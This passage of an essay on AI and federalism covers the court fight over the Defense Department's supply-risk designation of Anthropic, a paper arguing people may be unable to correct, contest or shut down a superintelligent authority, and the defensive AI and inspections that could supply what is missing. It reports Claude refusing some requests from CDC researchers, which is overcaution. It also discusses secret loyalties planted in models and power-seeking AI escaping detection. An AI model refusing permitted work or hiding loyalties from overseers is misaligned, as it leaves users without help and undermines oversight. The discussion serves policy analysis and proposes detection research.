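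In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that her order permanently blocked the designation.

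The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other statute, upholding the designation by two votes to one on September 25. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, saying it posed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

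The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute before Judge Lin requires a bad motive. The appeals court did not dispute her finding that Anthropic had no such motive. The majority held that the other statute requires only a reasonable concern that the product might fail, but the dissenting judge thought it also required malice.

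The two courts also interpreted the same incident differently. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The majority cited these refusals as part of the evidence that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. Judge Lin stressed that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

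On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18, the administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, noting that it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

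### What a company lacks that a state has

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, but the government could still get advanced AI from other companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. On the night of the ban, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the department's classified network. He said the agreement included similar principles on surveillance and the use of force.

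Because Hegseth had a choice of vendors, he could punish one company and reward another, which is the same advantage the center has in Weingast's game. Competition between suppliers protected the government from the company that refused it, just as it protects other customers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, did file a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did four technology trade associations, but filing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than turning down a contract.

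Anthropic would also have had trouble discovering a breach. Its restrictions were contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. Illinois, by contrast, could easily see soldiers arriving in Chicago.

The law also protects a company's refusal less than it protects a state's. Under *Printz*, Congress can't order a state's officers to carry out a federal program. Judge Lin protected Anthropic's rights to criticize the government and to be treated fairly, but she wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the government could still buy from a more compliant company.

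Supporters of the government can object that a company shouldn't be able to restrain it in this way. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential military AI reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. This is a good argument against letting companies make military policy, and Amodei agreed that such decisions belong to the department. But it supports choosing another supplier better than it supports telling every defense contractor to shun the one that refused.

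Congress could remove much of the problem by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. The limits would then apply no matter which company the department chose, and the public would not have to rely on one developer's willingness to lose business.

### When people cannot judge what an AI does

Federal checks also assume that people can tell when an official has overstepped. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government depend on "cognitive comparability", a rough equality of mental ability between rulers and the people they rule. The paper derives six tests for any AI with governing authority:

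- Its authority is legitimate.
- Others can hold it accountable.
- People can correct it or shut it down.
- People can effectively contest its decisions.
- Its powers stay limited to tasks that lower levels can't handle.
- The arrangement holds up under stress.

Rost first applies these tests to existing expert bodies and then to an imagined superintelligence with limited authority, which fails four of the six. Rost thinks better institutions might solve two of these failures by limiting its powers and making the arrangement resilient. The other two seem to need new political theory, because people couldn't follow the reasons for its decisions or effectively contest a ruler who would always be more capable than they were.

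The most important claim for federalism is that several checks would weaken together. A legislature, a court and a newspaper can each examine a central bank separately because each can understand enough of its work. If none of them can understand a superintelligence, the common-fault problem applies to the overseers themselves, and having all three adds little protection.

Subsidiarity would also be harder to maintain. If an AI does every task better than any government, a rule that assigns each task to whoever does it better will always favor the AI. Only a rule that lets lower levels keep whatever they can do adequately would limit the AI's authority.

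Rost's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how large a gap would have to be before oversight fails. Rost also treats failure on any one test as disqualifying, while admitting that existing institutions don't fully satisfy all six. Finally, Rost considers only a single authority, but several AI systems of similar ability could check one another even if people couldn't check any of them alone.

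When AI systems disagreed, people would still have to decide which one to believe. That may be manageable when evidence is easier to check than to find. An AI auditor might find a secret money transfer among millions of records and show it to a judge. The auditor would help less in a dispute over whether a complex economic plan quietly favored its author, since the judge might understand neither the plan nor the criticism.

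### What could supply the missing conditions

Supporters of multipolar AI can reply that federations also had to build these conditions, as the American states did when they replaced the Articles of Confederation.

Monitoring could reveal breaches. Inspectors can count chips and examine training records, and large computing centers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors would find it harder to detect a secret loyalty in a model or check how an army uses one on a classified network.

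Common rules would help most among developers in one country, where courts can already enforce them. Between countries, a treaty could set limits and provide for inspections, but a government that wanted to break it could usually withdraw or refuse to admit inspectors. The other members would then have to punish it themselves, as in a federation whose states must coordinate against the central government.

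Defensive AI could give the weaker side more time. In the example where an attack takes 15 days on average and succeeds 75 percent of the time, preparing the defense 10 days earlier reduces the attack's chance of success to about 5 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend systems that automatically find and repair software flaws, partly because such systems would also help people resist a dangerous AI.

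Defensive AI systems may need to be very thorough. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find one at random. The defender is safe only if both found the same one, a chance of 1 in 10. If each finds five, the defender must have fixed the same five the attacker found, and the chance falls to 1 in 252. The defender is certain to be safe only if it finds all ten. A defensive AI that finds half the flaws could therefore leave its owner exposed, especially if attackers can use the same tool.

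Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that encouraging more developers could backfire. It might shorten the lag between rivals, but humanity would then find it harder to agree not to build power-seeking AI and harder to detect and disable such systems.

Researchers could settle some of this by planting hidden loyalties in test models and asking models from the same developer and from rival developers to find them. If the rivals' models found many more, having several developers would provide a real check. If all the models missed the same loyalties, having more developers would add little.

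Security teams could also run timed exercises in which AI systems of different ages attack and defend copies of real networks. The results would show how long a lead an attacker needs and whether defensive tools reduce it.

Evidence about whether AI developers are independent of the state will have to come from real disputes. The most useful case would be another government demand that several developers could refuse. If rivals turned down the work that the first company lost by refusing, they would be acting more like the states in Weingast's game that resist together. If they took the work, a legal limit on the government would matter far more than the number of developers.
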